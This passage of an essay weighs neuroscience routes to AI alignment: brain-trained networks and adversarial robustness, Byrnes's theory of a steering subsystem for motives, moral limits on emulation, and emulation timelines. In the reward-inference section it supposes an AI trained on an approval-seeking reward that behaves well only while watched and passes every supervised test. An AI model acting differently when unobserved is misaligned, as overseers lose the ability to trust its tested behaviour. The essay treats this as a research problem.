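Combining the last two methods added up to one percentage point. This is useful because getting the same improvement from adversarial training alone might take twice the computation. But the teacher's activity was free of noise. When the team repeated the simulation with photographs and added noise, the benefit shrank and eventually vanished. A digital twin could help by filtering out noise, as the predictive model did for Li and colleagues.

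The gains from real brain data are therefore less impressive than they look. Most studies up to 2024 compared brain-trained networks with undefended ones, and the control networks that Shao and colleagues describe were also undefended. Such comparisons can't show whether brain data would improve a network that already has the standard defence. Mineault and colleagues also note that these teams recorded responses only to unaltered images. They recommend showing animals the attacked images too, and see limited prospects for improving robustness directly with brain data.

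Making a network robust doesn't necessarily make it more like a brain, either. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with recordings from two areas of macaque visual cortex, V4 and IT. The networks resembled one another, but their representations had moved away from both the monkeys' and those of ordinary networks, so a network can apparently become robust in a different way than a brain does.

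Building the necessary twins seems feasible. Pooling ten studies, Mineault and colleagues fitted the share of explainable variance that a twin captures after recording time t with the curve

share = σ(a log t + c)

where σ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1. They estimate that reaching 80% takes about 3 hours of recording in macaque V1, 8 in mouse V1 and 26 in macaque V4. The last figure is the most relevant if later areas help more, as Shao and colleagues' results suggest. The estimates assume that the test images resemble the training images, so they say little about attacks.

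Modeling one region is thus enough for the robustness claim, but the benefit for alignment is modest, because a system that sees as reliably as a person can still pursue a harmful goal.

### Where human motives may come from

In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Adam Marblestone describes a theory of motives by Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety. Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, learns a model of the world from experience, starting almost from scratch. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and its wiring is largely fixed by evolution. It produces the rewards and other signals that determine what the rest of the brain learns.

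Visual cortex belongs to the learning subsystem. The steering subsystem has its own simpler visual system, the superior colliculus in the midbrain, which detects things like motion, faces and threats.

The theory has to explain how fixed circuits can respond to concepts they don't contain. Somebody who makes a mistake in front of a scientist she admires feels ashamed, but evolution can't have wired the concept of a scientist into her hypothalamus. Byrnes proposes that the brain has hundreds or thousands of "Thought Assessors", circuits that learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. A minimal version would compute a prediction p from cortical activity x and adjust its weights w whenever the actual signal s differed:

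p = w · x

w(new) = w + η(s − p)x

Here η is the learning rate. Byrnes thinks, for example, that the hypothalamus triggers laughter when there are signs of mild danger but the animal is basically safe. When a baby laughs at being tickled, the assessor strengthens its connections from whatever cortical activity came before the laugh. Over the years that activity comes to include patterns for jokes and awkward situations, so a fixed rule about play fights can end up applying to puns.

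The anatomy gives the theory some support. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a review that has not yet passed peer review, point out that the mouse brain's greatest variety of neuron types is not in the cortex, where there are far more neurons, but in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. They describe the relation as

number of types ∝ N^k

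where N is the number of neurons. In the learning subsystem k is below 1, since a larger cortex mostly repeats the same few types of cell. In the steering subsystem it is above 1. They conclude that the deep structures contain many specialised circuits, each for a particular problem, and together act as the animal's reward function.

This pattern fits the theory, but it would also fit other explanations. For example, one of the circuits in which Chen and Macosko describe specialised cells controls swallowing, which has nothing to do with values. Stimulation experiments provide more direct evidence. In rodents, activating particular groups of these cells can cause thirst, itching, nausea or what looks like loneliness. People have reported despair, shame and extreme generosity when doctors stimulated their midbrain or hypothalamus, although these are individual cases. Marblestone himself describes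 the theory as far from validated in its details.

Its relevance to AI is also uncertain. Byrnes expects general AI to have an architecture like the brain's, with a learning part and a steering part. According to Asterisk, Byrnes's model of the brain has little to offer AI safety if large language models turn out to be enough for general AI.

### The conflict with limits on brain parts

If Byrnes is right, the parts of the brain that matter most for alignment are largely those that a cautious exemption would exclude: brainstems, pain circuits and reward circuits. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he traces compassion, friendship and the sense of justice to innate reactions in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Merker and Solms think experience begins in the upper brainstem. Chen and Macosko describe the steering subsystem as turning an animal's competing needs into pleasure,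 pain and drive.

A model of cortex alone might make matters worse. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that whole-brain projects will produce partial emulations first, and that companies will use these to make AI more capable long before anyone can copy a complete person. On Byrnes's theory, the cortex is a powerful learning system whose goals come from a separate steering subsystem, so emulating only the cortex would give AI developers its ability to learn without the motives that make some people kind.

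This worry applies more to some models than to others. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, evidently Byrnes, says that the danger lies in how a brain works out something new, not in what it already knows. The mouse twin stops learning once training ends, so it reveals little about how the cortex learns. A simulation with realistic rules for changing its synapses would reveal more, although it might be no more likely to suffer. A limit designed to prevent suffering can therefore allow the models that are most useful for building powerful AI.

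### Studying the motives without building a subject

A researcher could try to avoid the conflict by studying the steering circuits in small pieces. In the same comments, Byrnes describes the steering subsystem as a tangle of a few thousand neuron groups that do different jobs, such as tracking loneliness. Laboratories characterise about ten groups a year, so 3,000 groups would take 300 years. He therefore wants connectomes to help researchers decide which groups to study first.

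A model of one such group seems unlikely to be a subject of experience under any of the brainstem theories, since it would have no overall point of view and no body to regulate. But a social motive probably depends on several groups and on what the cortex has learned. To explain compassion, researchers would eventually have to combine models of these parts, and the combined model would need its own assessment. Research on living animals also raises moral concerns. To find the circuits for loneliness, researchers isolated mice until they were lonely.

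In the discussion, a critic who wrote *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes a different objection. Research on reward functions may be safe because it avoids the question of how intelligence works, but if so, it can't explain how a mind would keep its values while improving itself. Byrnes replies that nobody expects to solve this problem for future generations of humans. People try to raise children with good dispositions and accept that they can't predict every decision. That answer is fair for beings whose power grows slowly, but less reassuring for an AI system that might change itself many times in a year.

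Another way round the conflict is to infer the brain's reward function from data, which Mineault and colleagues include among their routes. The method works backwards from what an animal or person does to the rewards that would make it sensible. The difficulty is that different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Suppose somebody's reward for an action is

r = aW + bA

where W is how much the action helps another person and A is how much approval it earns. If every recorded good deed had witnesses who approved of it in proportion to the help, then W = A and r = (a + b)W. The data reveal only the sum a + b. Someone with a = 1 and b = 0 is kind, while someone with a = 0 and b = 1 wants to look kind, and they behave the same until nobody is watching. An AI system trained on the wrong one would pass every supervised test.

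Recordings from the hypothalamus might distinguish helping from approval, if different cells respond to each. A digital twin of those cells could predict their activity without simulating their circuits, much as a twin of the amygdala could for pain. Run in open loop, the twin would have no goals and no way to act. So this reply would keep most of the benefit while creating little moral risk in the laboratory. The risk returns when an engineer puts the inferred rewards into an AI system that learns and acts. Birch's brainstem criterion covers artificial equivalents, and a component that rewards a system for other people's happiness might be one. The moral question would then be about the AI system rather than the brain model.

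A still more cautious researcher could map the steering circuits without running the map as a simulation. A connectome stored as a file computes nothing, so it experiences nothing on any functionalist theory. Byrnes sees more value in understanding the brain than in copying it. He compares emulating a brain cell by cell to simulating a computer chip transistor by transistor, which would be too slow even to play the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time. But he admits that a connectome alone won't reveal which cells are responsible for compassion. Researchers would have to form hypotheses and test them on animals or on small running models.

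Inferring rewards from recordings looks like the most promising of the three replies for someone who accepts both the brainstem theories and Byrnes's account. None of the three makes a model of visual cortex relevant to motives.

### Emulation timelines and the speed of AI

Schons, who first studied emulation in the hope of aligning AI with human values, now says in Asimov Press that he is "less certain about this assumption, given the velocity of AI development". He also still sees scientific and medical reasons for emulation, such as running mental health experiments on a computer first.

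The published timelines explain his doubt. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, estimated that mapping the connectome of one mouse could take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and checking the traced neurons by hand would cost another $7–21 billion. Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million would be enough. He attributes the lower estimate to a method for enlarging brain tissue, protein labels that give neurons different colours, and PATHFINDER, software from Google Research that does much of the checking.

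A connectome is still not an emulation, and a human brain is more than a thousand times larger than a mouse's. Mineault and colleagues calculate that imaging a human brain within a decade would take about 50,000 electron microscopes at 2024 speeds. Researchers at Fudan University have simulated 86 billion neurons, but they guessed the wiring from a coarse MRI scan, and the simulation took about ten hours to produce five minutes of brain activity. Schons expects the first human emulation in the next few decades. The online FAQ *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives 2064 as Sandberg's median estimate for the technology.

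Zador and colleagues note in their October 2026 draft that some AI leaders predict artificial general intelligence within a few years. Zador's group sees large gaps in current systems, especially in dealing with the physical world and continuing to learn. But if Sandberg's estimate is right, the predictions would have to be off by decades for human emulation to arrive first. AI may speed up brain mapping, as PATHFINDER has, but if emulation requires advanced AI, it will come too late to be the safer alternative to that AI.

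Region-level models have the advantage here because they already exist, and twins of visual cortex could contribute to robustness now. If Byrnes is right, the work on motives should be more urgent than it is, judging by how few neuron groups laboratories study each year. A team could start with a connectome of only a mouse's hypothalamus and brainstem, which would take less time than one of the whole brain. It would then have to find out which of the mouse's circuits have human counterparts, since mice may lack some of the motives that people most want AI to have.
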